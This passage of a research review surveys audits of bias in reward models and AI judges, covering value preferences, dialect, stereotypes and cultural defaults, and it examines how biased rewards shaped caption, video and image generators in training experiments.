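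These results don't establish 100,000 pairs as a general threshold. The runs with 77,000 and 106,000 pairs used different collections of preferences, although the researchers found that this made little difference. Qwen began with a stronger tilt towards communion than Gemma, and its gap did not narrow with 77,000 pairs. The models in the last row came from another team, whose training method deliberately preserves the base model's ability to generate text. Christian and colleagues think this may preserve its values too. If so, the last row is better evidence about that method than about how much data ordinary training needs.

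### From scores to a trained chatbot

The 2026 paper describes the bias as affecting the behaviour of downstream language models, because training pushes a chatbot towards the highest-scoring answers. This prediction is reasonable, but the researchers did not train a chatbot on any of these rewards.

The formula gives a rough idea of what such a test might find. In the 2025 tables, the Llama-based model from the shared developer scored "freedom" at 3.36 and "love" at 2.28. With β = 1, that gap of 1.08 would multiply the odds of answering "freedom" instead of "love" by about 2.9. But the same model scored "LOVE" at 3.25, so writing the word in capitals raised its score by 0.97. When both words begin with a capital, the gap shrinks to 0.59, which would multiply the odds by 1.8. One-word scores therefore reflect capitalization as well as preferences between values, and the effect of capitalization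 can be nearly as large.

A fair test of the reward model's effect would train copies of one chatbot on two of the controlled reward models, which the team has published. Comparing a Gemma chatbot trained on a Gemma-based reward model with a Llama chatbot trained on a Llama-based one would mix that effect with differences that existed between the chatbots before the reward training.

Real answers are also longer than one word. In their 2025 study, Christian and colleagues used a technique developed for breaking chatbots' safety rules to search for high-scoring answers of several tokens, and found similar patterns. These answers were still much shorter than the paragraphs chatbots usually write. OpenAI's alignment blog describes a different kind of audit, which searches for the written rubric that best matches a reward model's choices between answers. This could reveal preferences that only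 show in full responses.

### When a difference in values becomes a harm

Neither "freedom" nor "love" is a wrong answer to the question, and no survey could show which a reward model ought to favour. The difference is more like a cultural default than a stereotype. A developer who chooses a base model for its speed or price also gets its bias towards one answer, probably without knowing. But that alone doesn't make anyone worse off.

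The agency and communion dictionary builds on research that found recommendation letters for academic jobs described women as more communal and less agentic than men. A judge that rewarded a chatbot for calling female applicants caring and male applicants ambitious would repeat that stereotype. The 54 questions cannot detect this, because none mentions a person whose group could be swapped.

The lowest-ranked tokens in the 2025 study came closer to showing a harm. In the Llama-based model from the shared developer, "homosexuals" had the second-lowest score of all tokens, below almost every fragment of code. In the Gemma-based version, "blacks" was among the lowest, close to "killers". Christian and colleagues suspect that the reward model learned to penalise words for minority groups because they appear disproportionately in the unsafe answers that annotators rejected. Hate-speech detectors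 have learned to penalise such words in the same way.

The plural name of any group is an odd answer to "What is the greatest thing ever?", and "pathologist" scored as low as "blacks". To be fair, the scores for group names should be compared with those for equally odd answers, such as "heterosexuals" and "whites". A list of the lowest scores doesn't provide that comparison. Still, a chatbot trained with such a general penalty could learn to avoid mentioning some groups even in harmless contexts.

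### Whose opinions earn the reward

Surveys provide an outside standard for judging reward models, which single words do not. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025), also a co-author of the 2026 study, compared seven open reward models with the opinions of Americans. Elle mainly used 493 multiple-choice questions from the Pew Research Center, with answers broken down for 60 groups by age, income, religion, party and other traits. Each reward model scored every answer to a question. Elle converted the scores into percentages with the same exponential rule that reward models use for preferences, then compared them with the percentage of each group that chose each answer.

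The measure of agreement runs from 0 to 1. For answers with a natural order, it depends on how much of the model's distribution would have to move, and how far, to match the group's. Suppose the options are "good", "neutral" and "bad", the model puts everything on "good", and the group splits evenly between "good" and "bad". Half of the model's distribution must move two steps, the maximum, so the agreement is 0.5.

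Overall agreement depended mostly on the choice of reward model. On a second dataset, from an international project on preferences about chatbots, agreement with respondents as a whole ranged from 0.732 for Beaver to 0.930 for Pythia7B. These figures are hard to interpret because high agreement may mean only that a model's scores lie close together. In the example above, a model that gave all three options the same score would reach 0.83, well above the model that confidently chose "good".

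The order of the groups by agreement was more stable across reward models. The average rank correlation between models was 0.67, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. It was 0.91 for income groups and 0.83 for political parties, but only 0.3 for ethnic groups and 0.05 for citizens versus non-citizens. The models agreed best with people from the American South and people with less formal education, and relatively poorly with some religious groups and people at the political extremes. Nearly flat scores might also explain part of this, since they would match divided groups better than groups with a firm common view.

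Elle argues that the order of a reward model's scores matters more than their overall level, because any two reward models with the same preference rankings would train a chatbot to the same result. This is true if training simply picks the highest-scoring answer, but not under the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, where a lead of 0.1 has a very different effect from a lead of 3. Matching a group's answers to survey questions also doesn't necessarily mean that a reward model favours that group's opinions in conversation.

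### Stereotypes in multiple-choice tests

The same study used two standard tests for stereotypes, BBQ and StereoSet. In one BBQ item, a Christian and a Muslim both run from the scene of a bombing, and the question is who probably planted the bomb. The right answer is that one cannot tell, unless the text adds that the Christian man confessed. StereoSet pairs a sentence about a member of a group with three possible continuations, of which one fits a stereotype, one contradicts it and one makes no sense. In both tests, Elle counted the option with the highest reward as the model's choice.

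A reward model could look good on one test and bad on the other. UltraRM was among the most accurate on BBQ, but on StereoSet it chose the stereotyped continuation most often, for every kind of group. Beaver tended to choose stereotyped answers on BBQ and never chose "unknown", but on StereoSet it divided its choices fairly evenly among the three options, including the nonsensical one.

Differences between the tests help explain their seemingly contradictory results. BBQ questions usually have a correct answer, which a capable model can work out. StereoSet questions have no correct answer once the nonsense options are ruled out, so a capable model must choose between the stereotype and its opposite, which reveals any lean. A model that can't recognise nonsense may appear unbiased only because it chooses almost at random. Across the tests, stereotyping varied a great deal from model to model,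 so auditing one reward model reveals little about another. On BBQ, all seven models did worse on questions about disabled people than on those about some other groups, such as women or Hispanic people.

Telling reward models which group to answer for hardly helped. Elle added descriptions such as "I was born as a female" to the prompts, in three different formats, and agreement with the groups changed little (effect sizes of 0.06 to 0.15). In most cases, agreement with a group was lower with its description than without it. In the StereoSet version of this experiment, two of the five models, Beaver and LLMBlender, became more likely to reward stereotypes. All of these models ran in 2024, and newer ones may respond better to such instructions.

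### African American English

Dialect allows a cleaner test than opinions do, because a speaker can express the same meaning in two varieties of English. A reward that depends only on content should be the same for both versions. Even so, two studies of African American English reached different conclusions.

In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) used rule-based software to translate 1,843 RewardBench items into African American Language, changing both grammar and spellings that reflect pronunciation. Each item has a question, a better answer and a worse one, and they translated all three. They then scored the original and translated answers with 17 reward models. After translation, the models gave the better answer the higher score less often, by 4 percentage points on average and by up to 7. The drop was statistically significant for 12 of the models. For the question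 "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?", one model correctly scored a refusal higher than an answer that gave out a PIN. After the question became "What my partner iPhone PIN?", it scored the answer with the PIN higher.

All 17 reward models scored a text higher in standard English than the same text in African American English, with effect sizes from 0.44 to 1.03. Even when the question was in African American English, all 17 gave more reward to a standard English answer than to one in the user's dialect. A chatbot trained on such a reward would learn to answer in standard English no matter how the user writes.

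But the translations may have caused part of this. African American English speakers who checked the pronunciation software rated its output 4.69 out of 5 for keeping the meaning but only 3.01 for naturalness, so the reward models may have penalised strange text as well as dialect. On 2,365 pairs in which people had written both versions, only six models significantly favoured standard English, while nine favoured African American English and two showed no clear preference. That test was also imperfect, because most of the texts were tweets and the researchers had to score them as answers to an empty question. Dialect audits need the same caution as *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025), which treats rewritten texts as imperfect comparisons when estimating how a feature such as sentiment affects a reward.

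Elle (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, kept the answer the same and changed only the dialect of the question. Ten reward models scored the correct answers to 1,200 reasoning problems, with each problem written in both standard English and African American English. Eight of the ten showed a significant difference between the dialects, but its direction depended on the task. Averaged over the models, rewards were 0.43 points higher for standard English in programming, 0.08 higher for African American English in logic and 0.14 higher for it in planning. The difference in mathematics was too small to distinguish from chance. All the effects were small, with a Cohen's d of at most 0.25. The direction also differed between two reward models from the Allen Institute for AI that were both built on Llama 3.1 8B. The one built from the raw pretrained version favoured standard English, and the one built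 from the instruction-tuned version favoured African American English.

The study also applied exhaustive token search, again with a question about the greatest thing ever. In nine of the ten models, tokens found only in the African American English texts, such as "wanna" and "lil", scored higher on average than tokens found only in the standard English texts. This is weak evidence of a preference for the dialect, because the standard English tokens included words like "Calculate" and "regardless", which are poor answers to the question for reasons unrelated to dialect.

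The studies seem to conflict mostly because they varied different things. Mire and colleagues' strongest results concern the dialect of the answer, while the 2026 results on reasoning problems concern the dialect of the question. This matters for training because a chatbot learns by comparing possible answers to the same question. If every answer to a question written in African American English scored 0.4 points lower, the difference would cancel out in the exponential formula, and the chatbot would learn the same thing as without it. So the flipping differences that Elle found would not by themselves change a chatbot's answers, although they could matter if a developer used raw scores to decide which conversations to keep as training data. A preference for standard English answers, or a failure to recognise the better answer, would not cancel out.

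The studies disagree about whether reward models have a general bias against African American English. The mixed results on human-written pairs in *Rejected Dialects* fit the 2026 findings better than the uniform results on translated text. A decisive test would compare answers to the same question, using questions and answers written by speakers of the dialect.

Even if a reward model clearly scored answers in standard English higher, that would not show which dialect users want. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which African American English speakers rated a chatbot that used their dialect as less trustworthy and less suited to its role than one that used standard English. The loss of accuracy is easier to judge, because users who ask questions in African American English deserve the better answer as much as anyone else. A reward model that picks that answer less often trains the chatbot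 less well to serve them.

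## Audits of reward models and judges across cultures

A household robot learning to lay the table may get its reward from a model with no information about whose table it is. If the model defaults to one society's customs, the robot will learn those customs wherever it works. Several recent audits test for such defaults, first in language models generally and then in reward models and judges.

### Defaults when a prompt names no culture

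*Fluent but Foreign* (Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues, 2026) compared the answers of 12 language models, six of them trained specifically for Indian users, with survey answers from India and the United States. In one test, the researchers asked the models 94 questions on which the two countries differ, without saying where the respondent lived. One question asks whether military rule is a good way to govern the country. Among Indian respondents, 30% answered "very good" and 17% "very bad", while 63% of Americans answered "very bad". Sarvam-M, the strongest of the Indian models, put 98% of its probability on "very bad", almost the same as Meta's Llama 3.1.

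Averaged over the questions, no model leaned significantly towards Indian opinion. A second test used ten questions that social scientists use to place countries on a map of values. The average American's answers were closer to the average Indian's than any Indian model's were. Training on Indian languages also added little knowledge of Indian customs. One Indian model answered 45% of questions about them correctly, against 57% for the Llama model it was built on. The largest gain in four such comparisons was three points.

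However, Sarvam-M's answer is too lopsided to match either country's. It is closer to the Americans' partly because their larger majority is on the same side.

*LUCid* (2026), a study of personalised assistants, found a similar default in open answers. When models had no information about the user, most of their replies to location-dependent questions assumed a Western setting. *Metaphors We Compute By* (2026) compared the metaphors models produced for ideas such as time, death and freedom, with and without a named country. For some ideas, the metaphors produced without a named country were closest to the American ones, but this did not hold consistently.

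The default also changes with the language of the prompt. For *Mitigating Cultural Bias in LLMs via Multi-Agent Cultural Debate*, Tan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 everyday questions in English and 100 in Chinese, on topics such as food, festivals and manners. When the questions were in Chinese, 38–48% of the answers reflected East Asian customs and 8–14% reflected Western ones, depending on the prompting method.

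Such percentages depend heavily on the judge that classifies the answers. Tan and colleagues had eight models classify the same GPT-4o answers to the English questions. A Llama model classified 10% of them as free of cultural bias, while the Chinese model GLM-4 classified 99% that way. A single judge's count is therefore weak evidence of how common a default is. Yet *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026), a review of 33 papers, found that researchers commonly use just one judge.

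### A benchmark for reward models

A language model with Western defaults might still make a fair reward model if it recognises the right answer for each culture. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark of 8,576 items to test this. It covers ten cultures, each with its own language, and four subjects: everyday knowledge, values, safety and idioms. The source material comes from guides to local customs, the World Values Survey, collections of toxic prompts and language-learning websites. GPT-4o turned much of it into questions and translated it, and three people edited the results.

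Each item has one right answer and three wrong ones. A strong language model wrote the right answer using reference text about the relevant culture, while the wrong answers came from models given text about a different culture. A reward model passes an item if it scores the right answer highest, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. Three people checked a sample of 200 items per culture and agreed on more than 80% of them.

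Qwen3-235B, a Chinese language model prompted to act as a judge, scored highest, averaging 76.5%. The best conventional reward model, built on Gemma 2, reached 73.0%. Models did best on safety and worst on values. These figures may somewhat overstate cultural knowledge, because only top models wrote the right answers, while 24 models of varying ability wrote the wrong ones. A reward model could therefore sometimes pick the right answer for its general quality.

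The scores don't show a simple Western advantage. Qwen3-235B was right on 83.4% of the German items but only 71.5% of the English ones, its second-lowest score, above only Arabic. A reward model built on Llama did best in English, at 77.5%. The items also differ between languages, so a lower score may only mean that the questions were harder. And because each question belongs to a particular culture, the benchmark cannot show which culture a reward model defaults to when a question doesn't specify one.

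Zhang and colleagues then tested the effect of language directly. They took 100 questions in each language, translated the answers into all ten languages, and scored every version against the original question. The better reward models scored more consistently, but language affected every model's scores. One model was fairly steady when the question was in Chinese, while two others favoured English answers. Like the preference for standard English, this preference would not cancel out in training. Identical scores may not be ideal, though, because a user who asks in Thai normally wants a reply in Thai.

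The last test measured how changes to an answer affect the reward models' scores. Suppose an answer reads "In China, guests wait for the eldest person to start eating." Changing "eldest" to "youngest" makes it wrong, while deleting "In China" leaves the custom intact. A good reward model's score should change a lot after the first edit and only a little after the second. The researchers made both kinds of edit to 300 answers about Arabic, Chinese and Spanish-speaking cultures, and also rephrased the answers or changed their language.

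Of the ten models tested, the three with the best benchmark scores reacted mainly to changes in the custom, while the other seven reacted more to the surface edits. A chatbot trained on one of these seven could earn a higher reward by naming the user's country than by getting the custom right. The researchers propose a training method, Think-as-Locals, to reduce this reliance on surface cues.

### Pictures with two readings

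The benchmark assumes that every question has a right answer for its culture. In *Jury Duty*, Lee, Sharma and colleagues (2026) studied questions on which people from two countries reliably give different answers. For example, people in the United States tend to associate convenience-store food with low quality, while many in mainland China see it as fresh and dependable. A judge's rating of a picture of such a meal has to match one view or fall somewhere in between.

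The researchers generated 626 images of food, clothing and buildings, half American and half Chinese, in matched pairs. Five American and five Chinese raters, all familiar with both cultures, answered a question about each image on a scale from 1 to 5. Raters agreed well within each group, with a Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement) of 0.86 for the Americans and 0.74 for the Chinese. The two groups' ratings were almost unrelated (a correlation of −0.12), and their average ratings differed by 1.77 points. Both groups identified which culture an image came from, so their disagreement was about its merits.

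Six judges, three from American and three from Chinese developers, then rated the images under ten prompts. The table shows the average distance between their ratings and those of each group of raters.

| Images | Distance from American raters | Distance from Chinese raters |
|---|---|---|
| American | 0.87 | 1.10 |
| Chinese | 1.83 | 0.94 |

Overall, the judges' scores were closer to the Chinese raters' scores than to the American raters'. A Western default would produce the opposite, but this isn't good evidence of a Chinese default. The judges almost never gave a 1 or a 2, even to the 213 images that the American raters scored that low. The researchers had deliberately included many images on which the two groups disagreed, and the Chinese raters scored most of these higher. A judge that scores everything generously will therefore be closer to the Chinese raters.

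Generosity doesn't fully explain why the judges were closer to the Chinese view. Asking them to answer as an American lowered some ratings, but on Chinese images five of the six stayed closer to the Chinese view. Showing them examples of human ratings moved them slightly further from the American raters. The developer's country shifted the balance by only about 0.1 points. By contrast, Gemma and Llama differed clearly over "love" and "freedom", although that comparison was between base models, not countries.

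For training, the difference in score between images matters more than the judges' distance from each group. On average, the American raters scored American images 2.20 points higher than Chinese ones, the Chinese raters scored American images 0.85 points lower, and the judges scored them 0.16 points higher. Suppose an image generator could answer a request with either kind of image, and each American image earned exactly 0.16 more. By the exponential formula, a generator that started at 50/50 would produce American images 54% of the time at β = 1 and 83% of the time at β = 10. So judges that seem to lean towards Chinese raters could still train a generator to favour American scenes.

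### Errors that local readers notice

In longer texts, a cultural default can show up as a detail that only a local reader finds odd. For example, a story set in Bangladesh might have its hero visit a coffee shop when local readers would expect a roadside tea stall. *JuICE* (2026) tests whether judges catch such mistakes. The researchers collected 1,050 stories, ideas and pieces of advice written by language models for readers in the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh. Two local readers and two language models marked the errors in each text, and local readers then checked every mark, confirming 7,470 cultural or linguistic errors.

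The best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, found 55% of the errors, and 46% of the passages it flagged contained an error. Its F1 score, which combines the two figures, was 0.51 out of 1. Because language models had first identified some of the confirmed errors, the researchers also tested the judges on only the errors that people had found. No judge caught more than 48% of these.

Judges did best on straightforward language mistakes and false statements. They did worse on connotation. For example, an Indonesian story used jasmine as a pleasant city smell, although many readers there associate it with funerals. Judges did worst on missing context. Even the six strongest found only 19–31% of the places where a text left out something local readers considered essential.

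The human labels have limits too. The researchers kept an error only if everyone who checked it agreed, so some of the judges' false alarms may be real errors that one checker rejected. Many annotators came from university communities, and older or less educated readers might have noticed different errors.

An error that the judge misses can survive training even if the judge doesn't score it higher than the correct version. If text about a coffee shop earns the same reward as text about a tea stall, a generator that started out writing about coffee shops will keep doing so.

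*Toward Cultural Alignment* (Ochieng, Ali and colleagues, 2026) compared judges with people from five African communities. Language models wrote 199 illustrated stories about everyday life with diabetes, and 19 community members scored the stories from 0 to 100 on how well they fitted their own culture. Five judges scored the same stories with the same rubric. The first column of numbers shows how closely the human raters agreed with each other, where 1 means identical scores.

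| Community | Agreement among raters | Correlation between judges and raters |
|---|---|---|
| Luo (Kenya) | 0.60–0.63 | 0.82–0.89 |
| Hausa (Nigeria) | 0.81 | 0.67–0.80 |
| Kikuyu (Kenya) | 0.60–0.63 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Xichangana (Mozambique) | 0.33 | 0.39–0.51 |
| AmaXhosa (South Africa) | 0.60–0.63 | 0.26–0.40 |

Disagreement among the raters may explain the modest correlations for Xichangana. These raters found nearly all the stories poor, with an average score of 24.5, and differed over which were worst, so there was little consistent ranking for a judge to match. Rater disagreement can't explain the AmaXhosa result, because the AmaXhosa raters agreed about as well as the Luo raters did. With around 40 stories per community, chance could shift a correlation considerably, but is unlikely to shift it from 0.4 to above 0.8. In one AmaXhosa story, *umxhentso*, a traditional dance, appeared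 as a food.

The judges also scored the Xichangana stories 35–45 points higher than the human raters did. This might do little harm in training, although it looks like the most serious failure in the study. If a judge adds about the same amount to every Xichangana story, the error cancels out when those stories are compared with each other, as it does for the dialect of a question. It would still matter if a developer kept every story above a fixed score. The weak AmaXhosa correlation is worse for training, because the judge would often reward the wrong story.

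### The instability objection

All these audits assume that a model has cultural leanings stable enough to measure. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, argue that survey-style tests often fail to show this. They gave five leading models of the time 180 opinion questions with survey answers from 15 countries, then reversed the order of the answer options or asked for an option's text instead of its number. These changes often moved the models' answers by more than the typical spread between countries, 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the questionnaire's format could change which country a model seemed to resemble.

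In another experiment, the researchers had the models judge job application letters that GPT-4o had rewritten to express opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. They varied whether the models compared two letters or rated each separately, whether the models had to give reasons first, and whether the prompt cast them as a hiring manager, an applicant or a careers coach. Each of these changes significantly shifted the models' preferences on three of the six cultural dimensions.

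The researchers also revisited a well-known finding that GPT-4o values lives in some countries above lives in others. They found a similar ranking when they forced the model to choose, but when they added a neutral option, it chose that option every time.

The objection most weakens the survey evidence for Western defaults. Agarwal and colleagues guarded against part of it by shuffling the answer options and varying the prompts. But a model can also match a country for reasons unrelated to its culture. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found that when models answered on behalf of different countries, their answers all clustered near the middle of the scale. In *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026), Google's Gemma 3 matched Chinese respondents slightly better than American ones, which the researchers attribute to the shape of the answer distributions.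 Even *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (2026), which did find a Western default, warns that closeness on a map of values may not predict how a model behaves in open-ended tasks.

Elle's comparison of reward models with American opinion avoids the effect of option order because a reward model scores each answer separately, although the wording of a question could still matter. The values items in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark also come from a survey, but the items on customs and idioms have answers that people can check.

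The objection has less force against JuICE, which compares judges with errors that people marked in actual texts. The researchers tried four prompts on each open model, and the F1 scores varied little, with a standard deviation of 0.02 or less. The judges in *Jury Duty* kept their lean under most prompts, in both English and Chinese, but they always rated one image at a time, and comparing two images directly might give a different result. Ochieng and colleagues used a single rubric, so a better one might improve the AmaXhosa correlations, though the same rubric worked well for the Luo stories.

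Instability also affects a reward differently from a survey, because a developer usually settles on the judge's prompt before training starts. If that prompt forces a choice between two lives, the ranking that Khan and colleagues found becomes part of the reward, even though a neutral option would have removed it. An audit should therefore use the same prompt, scale and answer options as the training run. Khan and colleagues recommend that researchers choose their methods in advance and try to disprove their own results, but they don't conclude that cultural tests are worthless.

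### From cultural scores to trained chatbots

Zhang and colleagues' study is the only one of these that trains policies, here chatbots, on the rewards it audits. The researchers started from one Llama-based chatbot and trained a separate copy with each of 17 reward models. They used a weak penalty for moving away from the starting model, equivalent to β = 20 in the exponential formula. They tested the trained copies on three sets of questions about regional knowledge and everyday life in different cultures.

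Chatbots trained with a reward model did better when that model had scored higher on the cultural benchmark. The benchmark score accounted for more than 60% of the variation in their results. Scores on a multilingual benchmark that covers only general abilities accounted for less than 10%, so the cultural score seems to provide information that a general score doesn't. The pattern was similar without training, when each of 20 reward models picked the best of 16 candidate answers.

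This is useful evidence that cultural weaknesses in a reward can reach a trained chatbot, but it doesn't isolate inheritance, because the 17 reward models also differed in base model, training data and settings, any of which could have affected the chatbots. GPT-4o graded two of the three tests, so the results also partly depend on how it judges culture. A cleaner experiment would train two copies of a chatbot on rewards that differ only in which country's customs they favour, then ask both copies questions that name no country.

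None of the three studies of judges trained a model with the judges' scores as the reward. Lee and colleagues warn that a judge's cultural bias can pass into the next round of training, but they didn't test this. Ochieng and colleagues and the JuICE team test judges as a substitute for human evaluators.

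## Training experiments with caption, image, video and text generators

Most tests of whether a biased score changes behaviour have used generators, which produce captions, images, videos or text. A generator, like a chatbot, is a policy only in the formal sense and doesn't act in a world. A caption that calls a woman a man doesn't affect the next photograph, but a robot that hands over a dishcloth changes the scene it faces next.

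Many of the scorers also differ from the language models that reward agents. Some are vision-language models such as CLIP. Others are models of human preference trained on people's choices between pictures, so their biases may come from those people.

### Captions

Qiu, Dou and colleagues gave an early demonstration in *Gender Biases in Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Image Captioning* (2023), which studied CLIPScore, a metric that uses CLIP to score how well a caption fits a picture. They collected 92,049 photographs of men and women, covering 88 professions, 52 activities and 39 objects, and used CLIPScore to rate two captions for each, one with the right gender and one with the wrong gender. For 55% of these 179 concepts, CLIPScore scored the right caption higher significantly more often for one gender than for the other. For example, it was more accurate for women with "washing" and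 "makeup artist", and for men with "praying" and "miner".

The researchers then used CLIPScore as the reward for a captioning model called FIBER. At each training step, FIBER wrote five captions, CLIPScore scored them, and the algorithm gave more weight to the ones with higher scores. FIBER got the gender wrong in 6.3% of its captions for the researchers' photographs before this training and in 6.8% afterwards. The share of words for which its error rate differed significantly between men and women rose from 58.6% to 61.3%, or about five more words out of 179.

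The researchers also tried a reward called CIDEr on COCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs. CIDEr measures how many words and phrases a caption shares with human-written captions.

| Reward | Gender errors on COCO |
|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 1.4% |
| CLIPScore | 1.6% |
| CIDEr | 1.2% |
| CLIPScore plus CIDEr | 1.3% |

These differences are tiny. The 95% confidence interval is 0.92% to 1.88% for the original model and 1.12% to 2.08% after training on CLIPScore, so the rise could easily be due to chance. The width of the intervals suggests a test of roughly 2,500 pictures, so the rise would be about five captions. The increase on the researchers' own photographs is more reliable, since those intervals don't overlap, but it is only half a percentage point.

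Errors rose slightly under CLIPScore and fell slightly under CIDEr, with the same starting model and pictures. The CIDEr run matters because reinforcement learning can magnify a model's existing tendencies even when the reward is fair. If errors had risen under both rewards, the training method would have been the obvious explanation.

CIDEr and CLIPScore differ in much more than gender bias. CIDEr compares a caption with captions written by people, who usually name the right gender, so it works partly as an answer key, while CLIPScore uses only the picture. The researchers' own photographs had no human captions, so they could compare the two rewards only on COCO, where the effect is least certain.

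### Videos

Cai, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *From Preferences to Prejudice*, traced bias from people's choices to reward models and then to a video generator. They began with two public datasets in which raters chose between pictures. When one picture showed a man and the other a woman, raters in HPDv2 tended to choose the man for 18 of 26 activities, while raters in Pick-a-Pic tended to choose the woman for 11 of 18 activities.

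Developers had already made reward models by training CLIP on these collections. To audit them, Cai and colleagues generated pictures of men and women from seven ethnic groups doing 42 activities, such as baking and fishing, and scored each picture against a description that didn't mention gender. CLIP scored women slightly higher, by 0.07 standard deviations. PickScore, trained on Pick-a-Pic, scored women higher by 0.12, while HPSv2.0, trained on HPDv2, scored men higher by 0.60. HPSv2.0's bias towards men must therefore have arisen during preference training. In the "love" and "freedom" audits, by contrast, the difference between Gemma and Llama existed before any reward training.

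The researchers then tuned copies of one video generator on these reward models and on HPSv2.1, a later version whose training data are not public. This tuning adjusts the generator's weights directly so that its frames score higher. They also built two reward models from 2.94 million pairs of pictures that matched in activity and ethnic group but differed in gender. The labels always favoured the man for one model and the woman for the other.

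To measure the results, the researchers prompted each generator with sentences such as "An East Asian person is baking cookies" and had three vision-language models classify the person in each video. The models' gender labels correlated closely with human labels (0.89). The table converts the paper's gender scores into percentages.

| Reward used for tuning | Score gap, men minus women | Videos showing men |
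|---|---|---|
| None | – | 90% |
| HPSv2.0 | +0.60 | 96% |
| HPSv2.1 | −0.10 | 61% |
| PickScore | −0.12 | 69% |
| Built to favour men | +1.53 | 98% |
| Built to favour women | −0.74 | 65% |

The last two rows are strong evidence of inheritance. The two rewards came from the same pictures with opposite gender labels, and the generator and tuning method stayed the same, so the labels very probably caused the 33-point difference in results. The first reward multiplied the odds of showing a man by about 5.1, and the second divided them by about 4.9. These similar changes in odds produced unequal shifts, 8 points up and 25 points down, only because the generator started close to 100%.

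The score gaps predicted the direction of every shift but not its size. HPSv2.1, with a gap of 0.10, moved the generator further than the reward built to favour women, which had a gap of 0.74. This may be because the gaps are averages. As Shapira and colleagues found for sycophancy, the effect of strong training depends more on which outputs score highest than on which score higher on average.

Cai and colleagues deliberately left out a neutral reward, because they expected it to reinforce the generator's existing lean towards men. Under the exponential formula, a neutral reward would leave the odds unchanged, although real training might not follow the formula. Without a neutral-reward run to show how much tuning changes the generator by itself, we can't tell how much of the fall from 90% to 65% came from the reward's preference for women.

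Combining rewards can also reverse the result. T2V-Turbo, a public video generator tuned on HPSv2.1 and two other scorers, showed men in 92% of videos, up from 88% for its base model, whereas tuning on HPSv2.1 alone greatly reduced the share of men in Cai and colleagues' experiment. An audit of one reward model may therefore give little information about a generator tuned on several.

The evidence on ethnicity is weaker. Some of the paper's scores for individual groups are lower than its own definition allows, so its overall measure of diversity is more reliable. When the prompt named no ethnic group, the chance that two randomly chosen videos showed people from different groups was only 14% before tuning and between 10% and 15% afterwards. The reward models scored the seven groups almost equally, so tuning with them was unlikely to change the mix much.

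Tuning also made people's apparent gender more consistent within each video. Under HPSv2.0, the share of videos in which it stayed the same in all 16 sampled frames rose from 88.5% to 98.3%. Cai and colleagues argue that this makes a stereotyped portrayal more persistent and harder to recognise as a fault. That may be true, but consistency from frame to frame is also a sign of better video.

### Changing one picture

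An image generator turns random numbers, called noise, into a picture that fits the prompt. A method called ReNO adjusts this noise step by step to raise one picture's reward score, without changing the generator's weights. The next picture starts from fresh noise, so nothing carries over to it. ReNO therefore shows how optimizing for a reward changes a picture, but not what a generator would produce after training on that reward.

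*Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) applied ReNO to three image generators. Generators seldom show a varied range of people when given a prompt such as "photo of a doctor", so the researchers had to search for suitable starting pictures, covering 120 combinations of four racial groups, two genders and 15 occupations. For example, they looked for noise that would produce an Asian female doctor from a prompt that mentioned only a doctor. They then optimised that noise for each reward, using the same neutral prompt.

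Many of the people in the pictures changed race. With HPS, a preference model from the same family as HPSv2.1, the researchers' classifier labeled 89.2% of non-White subjects as White afterwards. It did so for 76.1% with ImageReward, another preference model, and 36.2% with CLIP. White subjects nearly always stayed White. With ImageReward, more than 39% of the women also became men.

The researchers also reversed the process and looked for noise that lowered the reward. This tested whether the search had simply produced fragile starting pictures, which almost any adjustment would return to the generator's usual White doctor. Non-White subjects kept their original group more often than when the reward was raised, and with HPS and ImageReward some subjects from other groups came to look Black. It is therefore unlikely that the change to White subjects was only a return to the default.

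The exact percentages are less certain because the researchers used versions of CLIP both to find the starting pictures and to classify race, and HPS is itself a retrained version of CLIP. An error shared by these models could distort the result. The rewards are also hard to compare. The researchers followed ReNO's usual settings and multiplied HPS by 5 and CLIP by 0.01, but the two scores run on different scales, so it is unknown whether they influenced the images equally strongly.

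The scores are biased in the same direction as the changes. Abdel Magid and colleagues scored sets of pictures that differed only in the person's race or gender and in small details such as earrings. HPS and ImageReward generally ranked White subjects highest, even for unflattering descriptions such as "dishonest". For occupations, the reward models tended to score women higher in jobs that mostly women hold in the United States, and men higher in jobs that mostly men hold. A reward that follows employment statistics in this way penalises a picture of a female mechanic because female mechanics are unusual, even though the picture fits the word "mechanic".

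Optimisation also sexualised some pictures. For this test, the prompts gave the person's gender and often an everyday activity, such as eating a pizza or holding a book. Optimising for PickScore raised the share of pictures that a classifier marked as sexual or otherwise unsafe by an average of 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. Bare skin increased 2.3 times as much for women as for men. PickScore's training data come from anonymous users of a website who wrote their own prompts and chose the pictures they liked, so the score may reflect what those users wanted to look at.

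### Attractive faces and the source of the bias

A preference model could get a bias from the people who compared the pictures or from the model that developers retrained to build it. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett, 2026) provides some of the best evidence for distinguishing these two sources.

In one study, 47 people ranked sets of four faces. They were told that all the faces were AI-generated, but two in each set were real photographs. Comparing only the real photographs removes the possibility that a generator's best pictures also happen to show its most attractive faces. People still tended to rank the more attractive face higher, even when the instructions asked only about image quality, and this tendency was stronger when the instructions asked for aesthetic preference. They rated attractiveness after ranking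 the faces, so the ranking might have influenced the ratings.

The researchers then tested reward models on 100 faces, using software to change one of 40 traits at a time, such as hair colour or nose shape. In four of the five preference models, attractiveness was the trait that correlated most strongly with the score (0.49 to 0.68). It was not among the top five traits for CLIP, the starting point for several of these models. This suggests that the bias came from people's choices.

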